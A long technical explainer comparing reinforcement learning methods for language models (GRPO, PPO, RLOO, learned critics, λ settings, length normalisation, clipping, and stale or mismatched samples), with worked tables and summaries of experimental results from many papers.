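The algebra is sound, but it proves less than the title *RL in Name Only?* suggests. The gradient of log π is the direction that supervised learning would take to imitate an answer, so every REINFORCE update is a weighted imitation of the program's own behaviour. The same is true of an Atari agent, which imitates the games it won and avoids repeating the ones it lost. Reinforcement learning differs from ordinary supervised learning because the model produces its own training data, a score decides whether to encourage or discourage each sample, and fresh samples replace the old ones as the model changes. All of this remains true after the simplification.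 Samineni and colleagues accept much of this point. The abstract in the paper's NeurIPS conference listing calls the standard approach effectively equivalent to supervised learning, but adds that reinforcement learning "writ large" can be a great tool for language models. A later version uses the term "on-policy variant" of supervised learning, meaning one that trains on the current model's own output.

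The derivation and the fine-tuning experiment also weight answers differently. If one answer in five is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2 and each wrong answer −0.5. If four in five are correct, each correct answer gets +0.5 and the wrong one gets −2. GRPO therefore gives the most weight to rare successes and rare failures, and the model learns nothing from a question it always gets right. The derivation keeps these weights, but the experiment used a constant 0.5 for correct and incorrect answers alike. The similar scores suggest that the weights mattered little on these two tasks, but this is an empirical result that the algebra does not imply.

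Of the two assumptions, only the equal sharing of credit removes the question of which step decided the result. In Go, the moves also determine the position and the result also comes only at the end, but a player can still ask which move lost the game, and hardly anyone would call Go a bandit problem. Equal sharing is a design decision in GRPO rather than a fact about text. An algorithm can keep the same states and the same final reward and still give more credit to the step that solved the problem.

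### How dividing by length favours long wrong answers

In early 2025 DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which it had trained by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model. The model's answers grew steadily longer during training, which many people took as a sign that it was learning to reflect and check its work. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to equal credit combined with division by the answer's length. Liu and colleagues had already identified the division as the cause of a bias.

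GRPO sums the terms for an answer's tokens and then divides by the number of tokens. Every token should receive the full advantage A according to the equation above, so the division means the two views are no longer equivalent. The table shows the result for answers with an advantage of +1 or −1.

| Answer | Tokens | Push per token after division |
|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 100 | +0.010 |
| Right, long | 1,000 | +0.001 |
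| Wrong, short | 100 | −0.010 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −0.001 |

Each token in the short answer gets ten times as much encouragement as each token in the long one when both are right, and ten times as much discouragement when both are wrong. A model that cannot solve a problem therefore learns to write longer wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. They compared the two methods by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics problems. With GRPO, answers kept growing even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. Answers still lengthened as the reward rose, so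 the bias explains only part of the trend. But Dr. GRPO reduced the problem while still giving all tokens equal credit, as GRPO does, which is good evidence that the main problem was the division rather than the equal credit.

Liu and colleagues found the same division by answer length in all five popular open-source PPO programs they checked, though PPO's formula does not contain it and some of the code was older than GRPO. They suspect that it came from pretraining, where programmers pack text into blocks of a fixed length, so dividing by the length only rescales every update by the same constant. In reinforcement learning, answers vary in length, so the same division introduces a bias. If Liu and colleagues are right, developers made this error by carrying over a habit from language modelling, and would have avoided it by following the deep RL formula exactly.

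Some of what researchers had learned with GRPO still held after the bias was corrected. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the corrected method to repeat a comparison between training on correct answers and training on incorrect ones, and found the same trends. *λ-GRPO* (2025) treats Dr. GRPO as a partial remedy, along with DAPO, a similar method that weights all tokens in a batch equally. It proposes letting the model learn how much weight tokens should get.

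### Episodes that the model does not write alone

The whole-answer view no longer fits when an agent, before answering, receives search results or other text it did not write. *SeeUPO* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating a single-turn task as a contextual bandit and a multi-turn task as a true sequential problem, because in a multi-turn task the environment changes between the model's actions.

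A developer can still copy one advantage to every token the model writes, and the average gradient will be correct as long as the developer leaves the tool's text out of the sum. But the reward now depends partly on luck outside the model. Suppose an agent's search returns a useful page half the time, however well it searches. The agent answers correctly 80% of the time with the page and 20% without it, so its overall success rate is 50%. The table compares the final answer's advantage under a baseline for the whole episode and under one that accounts for the page.

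| Page and answer | Baseline for the episode (0.5) | Baseline for the turn (0.8 or 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Useful page, right answer | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Useful page, wrong answer | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Useless page, right answer | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Useless page, wrong answer | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The second baseline gives the agent more credit for succeeding without help and more blame for wasting a good page. It also cuts the variance of the advantage by about a third, from 0.25 to 0.16. An episode of twenty or fifty turns has more luck to remove, and a later mistake can easily hide a good early decision. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of agents that search and write reports, calls a single advantage for the whole episode simple and robust but slow to reward important early steps.

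Most proposed solutions treat each turn as one action, a compromise between a token and an entire episode. An early version, *ArCHer* (2024), has two levels. A critic scores each complete message, and that score is the only reward for the message's tokens. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) models the tool's replies as random events and attaches a reward to the last token of each turn, for use with either GRPO or PPO. The survey of search agents describes a similar method, MT-GRPO, which credits an early turn both for its own quality, such as how good a search was, and for the final outcome. The survey reports that this improves the training of agents that use tools over several turns.

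By 2026 there were enough of these methods to warrant a survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026). They differ mostly in where the score for each turn comes from. SWEET-RL, from Meta, trains a critic that is given information the agent lacks. TARL uses another language model to grade each turn, and it outperformed strong reinforcement learning baselines on τ-bench, a test of agents that use tools. ITPO scores turns without training a separate critic for them. On tutoring and recommendation tasks, it performed about as well as methods that train one, with much less computation. Much of this evidence comes from the methods' inventors, so it is stronger evidence that assigning credit per turn helps than that any one method is best.

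*VETTA* (October 2026) combines the turn and token levels. It trains one critic with two outputs, one value for each turn and one for each token. The turn's advantage measures how well the whole message did, and the token values, centred within each message, shift credit between its tokens. PPO then makes the updates. The combination improved the agents' performance, and the critic keeps only the early layers of the pretrained model, so it needs much less compute than the full-sized critics of early RLHF.

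## Does a language model need a learned critic?

VETTA trains a critic to assign credit to individual turns and tokens. By the time it appeared, most developers of reasoning models had stopped training critics. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li et al., 2026) gives the two usual reasons. A critic takes a lot of memory to store and a lot of compute to train, and its predictions seemed too unreliable to justify either. Both reasons are practical. A good critic makes learning faster and steadier in games and robot control, so the success of language models trained without one needs explaining.

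### How λ mixes predictions with results

In deep RL, a critic supplies the baseline, and its estimates can also replace the episode's actual result. If the critic estimates a robot's chance of success at 0.3 before a movement and 0.9 after it, the program can credit the movement with 0.6 immediately, however the episode ends. This method, called bootstrapping, reduces noise because the actual result also depends on luck and on everything the robot does afterwards, but it introduces bias whenever the critic is wrong.

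Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method behind the early teams' λ, mixes prediction and result. It starts from the change in the critic's prediction at each step, plus any reward:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

It then adds up the changes from that step onwards, with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, only the first term remains. At λ = 1, with γ also at 1, the predictions in between cancel and leave the actual reward minus V(sₜ), so the critic is only a baseline.

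Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem in three steps, with the key idea in the second. An accurate critic puts the chance of success at 0.3 before each of the first two steps and 0.9 before the third. The final answer is right and earns a reward of 1.

| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 | No critic, baseline 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine opening | 0 | +0.66 | +0.70 | +0.70 |
| Key idea | +0.60 | +0.70 | +0.70 | +0.70 |
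| Routine ending | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.70 |

With an accurate critic, λ = 0 picks out the step that mattered. But suppose the critic undervalues the key idea and predicts 0.2 after it instead of 0.9. At λ = 0, the step that solved the problem now gets an advantage of −0.1, so training discourages it, while at λ = 1 it still gets +0.7.

A λ of 0.95 has almost the same effect as a λ of 1 over three steps, but over 100 tokens it reduces the final reward to about 0.6% of its weight (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). The critic's predictions get the other 99.4%, and nearly two thirds of the total weight goes to its predictions for the next 20 tokens. The early teams had set γ to 1 so that a late reward would count in full, but they kept a λ that shrinks that reward much faster than a γ of 0.99 would have.

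The two kinds of shrinkage are not equally harmful, because λ shifts the lost weight to the critic instead of discarding it. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) points out that a perfect critic would keep the average gradient correct even with λ below 1. The harm from lowering λ therefore depends on how good the critic is.

### Early evidence against the critic

The first evidence of a problem came from OpenAI's own summarization project, where Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic its own network instead of having it share one with the policy, as in OpenAI's 2019 work. The separate networks reached clearly higher rewards. They also made it possible to initialize the critic from the reward model, which had already been trained to judge summaries. But a separate critic doubles the memory PPO needs. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the critic for a 7-billion-parameter model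 at 112 gigabytes, including the optimizer's data. The comparison shows only that sharing a network does harm, so whether a separate critic is worth the memory remains open.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether the critic's predictions were a useful substitute for the reward. They trained Llama-7B on the dialogue data with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The training reward was highest at 1 and fell steadily as λ fell. They concluded that a pretrained model's updates are already steady enough that reducing noise further doesn't justify the added bias.

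The sweep supports the narrower conclusion that the inherited value, λ = 0.95, was the problem. Anyone using PPO could have changed it by editing one number. With answers of roughly 40 tokens, the first token received about 13% of the reward's weight at 0.95 and practically none at 0.5. At every setting below 1 in the sweep, most of the reward didn't reach the start of the answer. For answers of up to 8,192 tokens, Venkatraman and colleagues chose λ = 0.999888, which leaves the first token with 40% of the weight at that length. A little bootstrapping can evidently help, since this value did significantly better than λ = 1 on a mixture of reasoning puzzles, though they ran only two repeats.

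### Taking the baseline from other answers

A developer who wants to know how hard a prompt is can skip the critic and have the model answer the prompt several times. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each of k answers with the average of the others:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1)

Each answer's own reward stays out of its baseline. The baseline is therefore independent of the answer, and subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged. GRPO, by contrast, includes each answer in its own baseline, the group average R̄, before it divides by the standard deviation σ:

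Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ

Suppose the model answers a question four times and gets it right once, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0.

| | Right answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO baseline | 0 | 1/3 |
| RLOO advantage | +1 | −1/3 |
| GRPO baseline | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference from the baseline | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO advantage, with σ = 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The differences in the fourth row are exactly three quarters of the RLOO advantages. The group average is 1/k of the answer's own reward plus (k − 1)/k of the RLOO baseline, so Rᵢ − R̄ always equals (k − 1)/k times the RLOO advantage. Multiplying every advantage by this constant has the same effect as slightly lowering the learning rate, so only the division by σ makes GRPO's advantages meaningfully different from RLOO's.

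A group average is a noisy estimate of the prompt's true value, but the noise is modest. If the model succeeds with probability p and gives k answers per prompt, the RLOO baseline has a variance of p(1 − p)/(k − 1). With four answers, the advantage's variance is a third larger than it would be with an exact baseline, and with eight it is a seventh larger. Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that for p = 0.5, going from 8 answers to 16 reduces the baseline's typical error only from 0.19 to 0.13. The change also halves the number of different problems that fit into a batch. So with eight answers per prompt, even a perfect critic could improve little on the baseline at the first token, and to add more it would have to judge the answer partway through.

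All this depends on text being easy to restart. Kazemnejad and colleagues report that a single GPU can generate up to 5,000 tokens per second with a 7-billion-parameter model. Eight attempts by a robot from the same starting position, by contrast, would require eight identical robots in identical rooms, or seven careful resets. Even with text, though, training has to wait for the slowest answer in each group, which is a growing problem as answers get longer.

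### Where the 32 points came from

The best-known results against PPO come from Ahmadian and colleagues, who compared it with RLOO with four answers per prompt. RLOO's win rate was 77.9% on summaries, compared with 67.6% for PPO, and 64.1% on dialogue with Llama, compared with 32.0% for PPO. These results don't isolate the effect of the critic, because PPO and RLOO differ in several ways. Two intermediate methods help separate the effects of those differences.

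| Method | Use of the critic | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Baseline, and partly in place of the reward | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Baseline only | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | None; running average of past rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four answers | None; average of the other three | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

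On dialogue with Llama, RLOO scores 32.1 points higher than PPO. About 20 of those points separate PPO from vanilla policy gradient, though both train a critic. Replacing the critic with a running average adds only 3 points. RLOO adds another 9 over the running-average method, partly because it generates more answers per prompt. On summaries, replacing the critic with a running average accounts for 0.3 points of a 10.3-point gap.

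The PPO run's answers were also oddly short, averaging 16.5 tokens on dialogue with Llama, against 39.1 for vanilla policy gradient and 60.6 for RLOO. A chatbot that replies in a dozen words will lose most comparisons with one that replies in full. Bootstrapping may have shortened the answers, or better settings might have prevented the problem. Either way, the 32-point gap is poor evidence of how a well-tuned PPO would have done. The smaller gaps in the middle of the table are more informative, and they suggest that a critic used only as a baseline made little difference on short answers.

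### How well does a critic judge unfinished work?

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the accuracy of the critic's predictions directly. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B and the 1.1-billion-parameter RhoMath on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. To estimate the true value of an unfinished solution, they had the model complete it 256 times and counted the successes, then compared the result with the critic's prediction.

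On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model's critic often mistook hopeless solutions for promising ones and promising ones for hopeless. The share of its predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose only to about 65%. It also did badly on the more important test, which was ranking. When five possible next steps were sampled from the same point, the critic gave its highest score to the best one barely more often than the one time in five expected by chance, and this was true for most of training.

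By the usual measure this was a good critic. Explained variance is the share of the variation in rewards that the predictions account for:

EV = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

A perfect critic has an explained variance of 1, and a constant guess has 0. Kazemnejad and colleagues' critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can score that high and still rank the steps within a problem almost at random. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that only separates the easy problems from the hard ones has an explained variance of 0.81, but it cannot distinguish a good step from a bad one within any problem. A group average would give the developer the same information without a second network.

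Li and colleagues found this pattern in their own critic. Given the first 256 tokens of each solution, it distinguished the attempt that would succeed from the one that would fail in 96% of pairs, mostly because it detected hard problems. When both attempts were at the same problem, its accuracy started near chance but reached 84% once 4,096 tokens were visible, so a well-trained critic can learn something about the reasoning itself.

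Kazemnejad and colleagues then removed the critic from PPO. Their method, VinePPO, instead estimates the value at each reasoning step by sampling nine continuations and averaging their rewards. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it, and the rest of PPO is unchanged. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both collections, and its lead was larger on MATH. Each round of training took up to twice as long as PPO's with the larger model and up to five times as long with the smaller one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy 1.5 times faster overall with the larger model and 3 times faster with the smaller one.

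The experiment counts against the learned critic but supports its purpose of assigning credit to single steps, which improved training when the credit was accurate. Kazemnejad and colleagues trace the mistake to a habit of deep RL. An agent that starts from random weights improves most if the developer uses compute to gather more experience and accepts rough updates. They argue that when a model is already capable, it is better to use the compute to make each update more accurate.

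VinePPO's central idea also came from deep RL. The 2015 TRPO paper describes a "vine" variant that estimates values from extra samples, and notes that it needs an environment that can return to an intermediate state. Text generation meets this requirement, so deep RL offered a good alternative to a learned critic that the first language model teams did not use.

The method needs more extra continuations as the answer gets longer and as the number of samples per step increases, so solutions of many thousands of tokens require a lot of computation. *From Reasoning to Agentic* adds that feeding the text back into the model may not reproduce its original internal state exactly, so the estimate is unbiased only for the restarted process.

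### GRPO goes back to the robots

If critics are unnecessary because of something special about language, removing them in other domains should hurt performance. de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Without Critics?* by applying GRPO to five classical control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a jointed arm (Acrobot), driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCarContinuous), and making two simulated bodies run (HalfCheetah and Humanoid). They gave each method a million steps of experience and repeated it ten times. They also tried PPO with no baseline and with several simple ones, such as the average return of the batch.

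PPO with its critic beat GRPO and all the other critic-free methods in every task except CartPole. That exception is weak evidence for GRPO, because PPO often reached the maximum score and then got worse, probably from too many updates, and de Oliveira and colleagues had not tuned it to prevent this. In HalfCheetah, no critic-free method learned anything at γ = 1. The other tasks can end early, which separates good episodes from bad ones, but a HalfCheetah episode always runs its full length.

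The control tasks have no prompts, so the team formed each group from eight episodes that ran in parallel. This is a flaw in the test, because those episodes may have started from different states, and their average does not measure how hard any particular start was. Smaller groups did better than larger ones, which de Oliveira and colleagues take as a sign that mixing unrelated episodes hurts. PPO also updated after every 128 steps, while the critic-free methods waited for the length of a full episode and so updated less often for the same amount of experience. The experiment does not show that GRPO with proper groups would fail at control, but it does show that a developer who moves GRPO out of the setting where its baseline is accurate and easy to compute, without changing anything else, is usually better off with a critic, so the belief in critics was sound for the kind of task it came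 from.

### The critic returns

In 2025, two projects kept PPO and repaired its critic. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, VC-PPO, as addressing two faults. A new critic starts out biased, so VC-PPO trains it for a while before the policy changes. The signal from a distant reward fades, so VC-PPO trains the critic with λ set to 1. The second project, VAPO, came from an overlapping team and adjusts the policy's λ to the length of the answer. Venkatraman and colleagues expect this to work better than a fixed value, and their result with a λ of 0.999888 is consistent with that.

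In Shan and colleagues' comparison, VC-PPO performed only slightly better than critic-free training, even though it requires a full-sized critic and an extra stage of training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. VC-PPO learned faster than GRPO and RLOO at first, but it finished at 50.4%, compared with 50.2% for GRPO and 49.9% for RLOO.

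Shan and colleagues suspected that the critic's design was at fault. An ordinary critic reads a partial solution and outputs a number in a single pass through the network, without intermediate reasoning. To judge whether a half-finished proof will succeed, it may need to continue the proof. They support this with a result from complexity theory that some value functions require more sequential computation than a transformer of any practical size can do in one pass. This result concerns the hardest cases and may not apply to school mathematics. But when they trained critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict one fixed policy's success, the larger critics were hardly more accurate than the small ones, as predicted, and the results varied sharply between repeats.

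Their alternative, GenAC, uses a critic that writes out its reasoning, then gives a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate, because a stronger model is more likely to turn the same half-finished solution into a correct answer. Knowing the policy matters a great deal. GPT-5, with the same prompt but no training for the task, had a mean squared error of 0.129, while the trained 8-billion-parameter critic had 0.051. When choosing among eight possible next steps, the generative critic picked the best one 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for chance.

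Policies trained with GenAC averaged 51.9% across six benchmarks, about 1.7 points above GRPO. The gain came mainly from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and GRPO scored higher on AIME 2025. Each round of training took about 2.1 times as much computation as ordinary PPO. Shan and colleagues aimed to show what an accurate critic could achieve and left the issue of computation for later.

A critic can be improved with fewer resources by showing it information that the policy never sees, such as a reference solution. Venkatraman and colleagues, whose team was led from Mistral AI, call this a privileged value function and credit the idea to earlier work on simulated robots. The average gradient stays correct as long as the extra information does not depend on the token that the critic is judging. The critic can therefore also see the other answers in the group and their rewards, but not the part of the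 current answer that comes after that token.

They tested a 4-billion-parameter model in four settings, and the privileged critic gave the best training reward in all of them. Its largest gain over an ordinary critic came in Sudoku, where the policy fills in one cell per turn. The privileged critic can compare a partial grid with the completed one, whereas an ordinary critic has to partly solve the puzzle to predict whether the grid can still work out. The ordinary critic did worse there than a plain group average. In a code-reading task, the privileged information was the other three answers, so the method does not always need a reference solution. The critic still needs its own GPUs, and they matched the number of generated answers across methods but not the total computation, so the comparison with group averages somewhat favours the critic.

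Other methods use a critic only when it reduces noise. A new critic's errors can add more noise than its predictions remove. If the true values of the states in a batch have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, a constant baseline is better. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *EVPO* that, if those errors are independent of the random variation in the rewards, the critic's explained variance is positive exactly when its errors vary less than the true values do. Their method computes explained variance across several attempts at the same prompt, so recognizing hard problems doesn't raise the critic's score. If the explained variance is positive, the method uses the critic's prediction as the baseline. Otherwise, it uses the group's average reward.

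Two experiments also tested the idea directly. Adding noise to a finished critic made the policy worse, and ignoring a new critic for the first 25 or 50 steps made the policy learn faster. The table gives success rates on two grid puzzles (Sokoban and FrozenLake), a simulated shop and competition mathematics.

| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
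| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

Each figure is the best checkpoint's score on only 32 tasks, with 16 attempts at each, so the small differences on mathematics mean little. The differences between PPO and GRPO are much larger on the other three tasks, where the model acts over several turns. In FrozenLake, the environment is also partly random. Deep RL researchers developed critics for these conditions. EVPO's drawback is that the developer has to train and store the critic throughout, even while the method isn't using it.

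Venkatraman and colleagues' second method, TETHER, blends the two baselines instead of switching between them. It starts with only the group average and continually adjusts the critic's share to the value that would have best predicted earlier rewards. It outperformed an ordinary critic on all four tasks they tried. Compared with the group average, it did better on two tasks, equally well on one and worse on Sudoku, so it is a safer way to add a critic but does not guarantee improvement.

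Li and colleagues went furthest by using the critic as the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model and its critic on mathematics with ordinary PPO, then froze the critic and continued training the model with the critic's scores in place of the check on the final answer. The policy did as well as one trained with the check throughout. The critic can also score unfinished answers. When the team cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, which left about half of them incomplete, training with the frozen critic produced a better policy than training with the check under the same limit, with 19% fewer GPU-hours.

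The saving in labels is smaller than it sounds, because the critic had already learned from about 560,000 checked answers. The critic also tended to score the longer of two answers to the same problem lower, even when both had the same outcome. A policy trained on the raw score stopped reasoning. Li and colleagues had to correct the score for length and reduce it to a pass or a fail, so that the policy gained nothing from raising a passing score further.

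They also dispute that critics cause PPO's instability on long answers. Their early runs failed in the usual ways, but the failures subsided when they kept the critic and took one small update per batch instead of many. If this holds for other models, some developers removed the critic to fix a problem caused by how they updated the policy.

Researchers were still working on critics in late 2026. *TPPO* (2026) tries to improve how the critic learns without extra labels or sampling, and it mentions two other attempts from the same year, HL-Gauss PPO and SPPO. HL-Gauss PPO trains the critic to choose between ranges of values instead of estimating a number. SPPO returns to treating the answer as one action, with a critic that predicts a single value.

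### Why does training without a critic work?

Classical theory predicts that a method without a critic, such as GRPO, should do badly at assigning credit over long episodes. In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why GRPO succeeds anyway. They argue that the backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights, already contains the information a critic would supply.

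In a transformer, each position draws on the internal states of earlier positions through attention. The backward pass follows these links from later tokens to earlier ones. Training therefore adjusts an early position for its effect on everything that came after it, even though GRPO gives every token the same advantage. Asadulaev and colleagues prove that, in a smoothed version of text generation, this backward signal equals on average the slope of the expected reward with respect to the state.

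The proof assumes that actions and rewards vary smoothly and that randomness enters as added noise. Tokens are discrete, and the chain of calculation breaks wherever the model samples one. For each break, the paper bounds the missing part by a constant times √(H / log |V|), where H is the entropy of the model's choice and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The bound is small when the model is almost sure of its next token, as a pretrained model usually is.

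The theory may explain how early computations come to support later ones, but it doesn't show whether a critic is useful. It concerns the average direction of the update, which the policy gradient formula makes correct with or without a critic. Developers train critics to reduce the noise around that average.

Kazemnejad and colleagues' measurements suggest a simpler explanation. Most steps in a mathematical solution hardly change the chance of success, so giving every step the same credit does little harm. The group average already captures how hard the problem is, which is the easiest thing for a critic to learn and nearly all that an ordinary critic learns. This would also account for Pan and colleagues' results on the grid puzzles, where GRPO succeeded at most half as often as PPO in Sokoban and FrozenLake. A single push can make a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable, and a single step can end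 a game of FrozenLake.

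## How tightly must each update be restrained?

PPO adds a critic to the basic policy gradient to make updates less noisy, and clipping to limit how far they can move the policy. RLHF also has a KL penalty, which is easily confused with clipping. Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch of answers, usually a few updates earlier. The KL penalty compares it with the reference model, which normally stays frozen for the whole run.

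Suppose training makes a token 20% more likely in every round. After 37 rounds, its probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.85. Clipping never takes effect, because PPO compares the token's probability only with its value at the start of each round, and a 20% increase is within the usual limit. The KL penalty depends on the total change over all 37 rounds, so it reaches about 6.7 times β.

### What clipping does

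For each token, PPO calculates the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

ρ = π(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

It then maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

The clip function returns ρ if ρ lies between the two limits, and otherwise returns the nearer limit. With ε at its usual value of 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

| Advantage | Ratio ρ | ρA | Clipped version | Smaller of the two | Does the token still affect the update? |
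|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Yes |
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Yes |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Yes |

When the smaller value is one of the fixed limits, its gradient is zero, so the token doesn't contribute to the update. This happens only if the token's probability has already moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours. If the probability has moved the wrong way, PPO can still correct it. On the first update after fresh sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect.

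The fear behind this rule comes from the way an agent gathers its own experience. If one oversized update ruins the policy, the next batch consists of bad play, and the agent may never recover. TRPO, PPO's forerunner, came with a guarantee against this. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived a version for text:

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L − 2ξT(T − 1)D²

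Here μ is the policy that generated the answers, π is the new policy, and J is a policy's average reward. L is the improvement predicted from the samples, ξ is the largest possible reward, and T is the maximum length in tokens. D is the largest shift at any single step, measured by total variation, the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. If the right-hand side is positive, the update cannot make the policy worse.

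But the guarantee is very loose. With rewards of at most 1 and answers of 1,000 tokens, a D of only 0.001 makes the last term about 2, which is more than any possible improvement. A second version, based on the average shift, suits long answers better. The theory gives a reason why some limit should help, but developers have to find a useful one by experiment.

### Removing the limit

Ahmadian and colleagues tested their expectation that destructive updates are rare in a pretrained model. They trained Llama-7B on the dialogue data using PPO with and without clipping, and the reward curves hardly differed. Across all their datasets and models, PPO clipped less than 5% of the loss in an average batch. They then removed the ratio as well, with λ at 1, which turns PPO into the vanilla policy gradient, and the reward rose slightly, if anything. They concluded that the policy changes so little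 between updates that its samples are practically always current.

Clipping looks like a safeguard that did little good in early RLHF but added almost no overhead, since PPO only has to store one old probability per token. However, the small share of clipped tokens doesn't prove that a limit is unnecessary, because a few updates can cause most of the damage.

Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should eventually get all of them right. Without any limit on updates, performance collapsed even with a tiny learning rate. They then looked for the mildest rule that would prevent the collapse, and found it was enough to ignore any update that lowered a token's probability by 0.5 or more in an answer with a negative advantage. Such updates made up at most 0.5% of the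 total. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose to prevent the collapse. Qi and colleagues suspect that heavily penalizing high-probability tokens corrupts what the model has learned.

Ahmadian and colleagues trained on short answers and had no such trouble. By 2026, developers were training on much longer answers, often written by a slightly different version of the policy than the one being updated.

### Stale samples

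In ordinary training, the hardware that updates the weights is idle while the model generates answers. Asynchronous training generates answers and updates the weights at the same time on separate machines, so the copy generating answers may be several updates behind the copy being trained. According to *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?*, a survey of such systems, nearly all leading developers of open-weight models use this method and report two to three times the throughput.

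PPO's ratio also corrects for the batch having been sampled from an older copy of the policy. If the older copy answers "Canberra" with probability 0.3 and the current policy would do so with probability 0.6, the batch contains half as many of these answers as the current policy would produce. Weighting each one by ρ = 2 makes up the difference. This correction is called importance sampling.

The old policy therefore has two roles in PPO. It generates the samples, and it is the centre of the limit. Li, Wu and Shen (2026) explain in *A-3PO* that this is a problem when samples are stale, because the limit then holds the policy close to an outdated version of itself. The remedy, from a 2022 paper by Jacob Hilton, Karl Cobbe and John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, is to separate the two roles. The copy that wrote the answer is used to compute the importance weight, and a more recent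 policy is the centre of the limit. This method stabilized training on video games before anyone applied it to language models, so both the original rule and its remedy came from deep RL.

Calculating the recent policy's probabilities requires an extra pass through the network, which took four to eight seconds per training step in Li, Wu and Shen's experiments. A-3PO estimates them by interpolating between the logarithms of the old and current policies' probabilities, giving the old policy less weight the further behind it is. Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took 14.5 hours with the estimate, 16.1 with the exact calculation and 26.2 without asynchronous training, so most of the time saved came from asynchronous training. Both asynchronous runs also scored about 0.62 on held-out problems, compared with 0.44 for the synchronous run. But they used a different objective, so the comparison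 doesn't show that stale samples are harmless.

### Two programs, two probabilities

Even a fully up-to-date copy can differ from the policy in training. Developers usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and calculate updates with another. Both load the same weights, but computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. As a result, the two programs end up with different probabilities for the same token.

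*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of this mismatch with VeXact, a text generator whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. With an ordinary generator, the average disagreement was small, but the log probabilities of a few tokens differed by nearly 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. In one answer, the generator continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break.

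The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with REINFORCE, which has no clipping, and changed only the generator. With the ordinary generator, the training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26 after step 280, while with VeXact it kept rising and reached 0.75. The reward on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition ended at 0.07 with the ordinary generator and 0.53 with VeXact, so rounding differences alone can evidently make training fail.

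Ordinary clipping did not prevent this. The same team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, which clips its updates as PPO does. In one common set-up, where the training program recalculates the old probabilities, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps and eventually to almost nothing, while the VeXact run stayed around 0.93. Using the generator's probabilities instead avoided the complete collapse, but the reward still dropped to about 0.4. The team suspects that the optimizer exploits numerical quirks of the training program that don't carry over to the generator. In a small test of this, 17.3% of the token probabilities moved against their advantage after an update, compared with none under VeXact.

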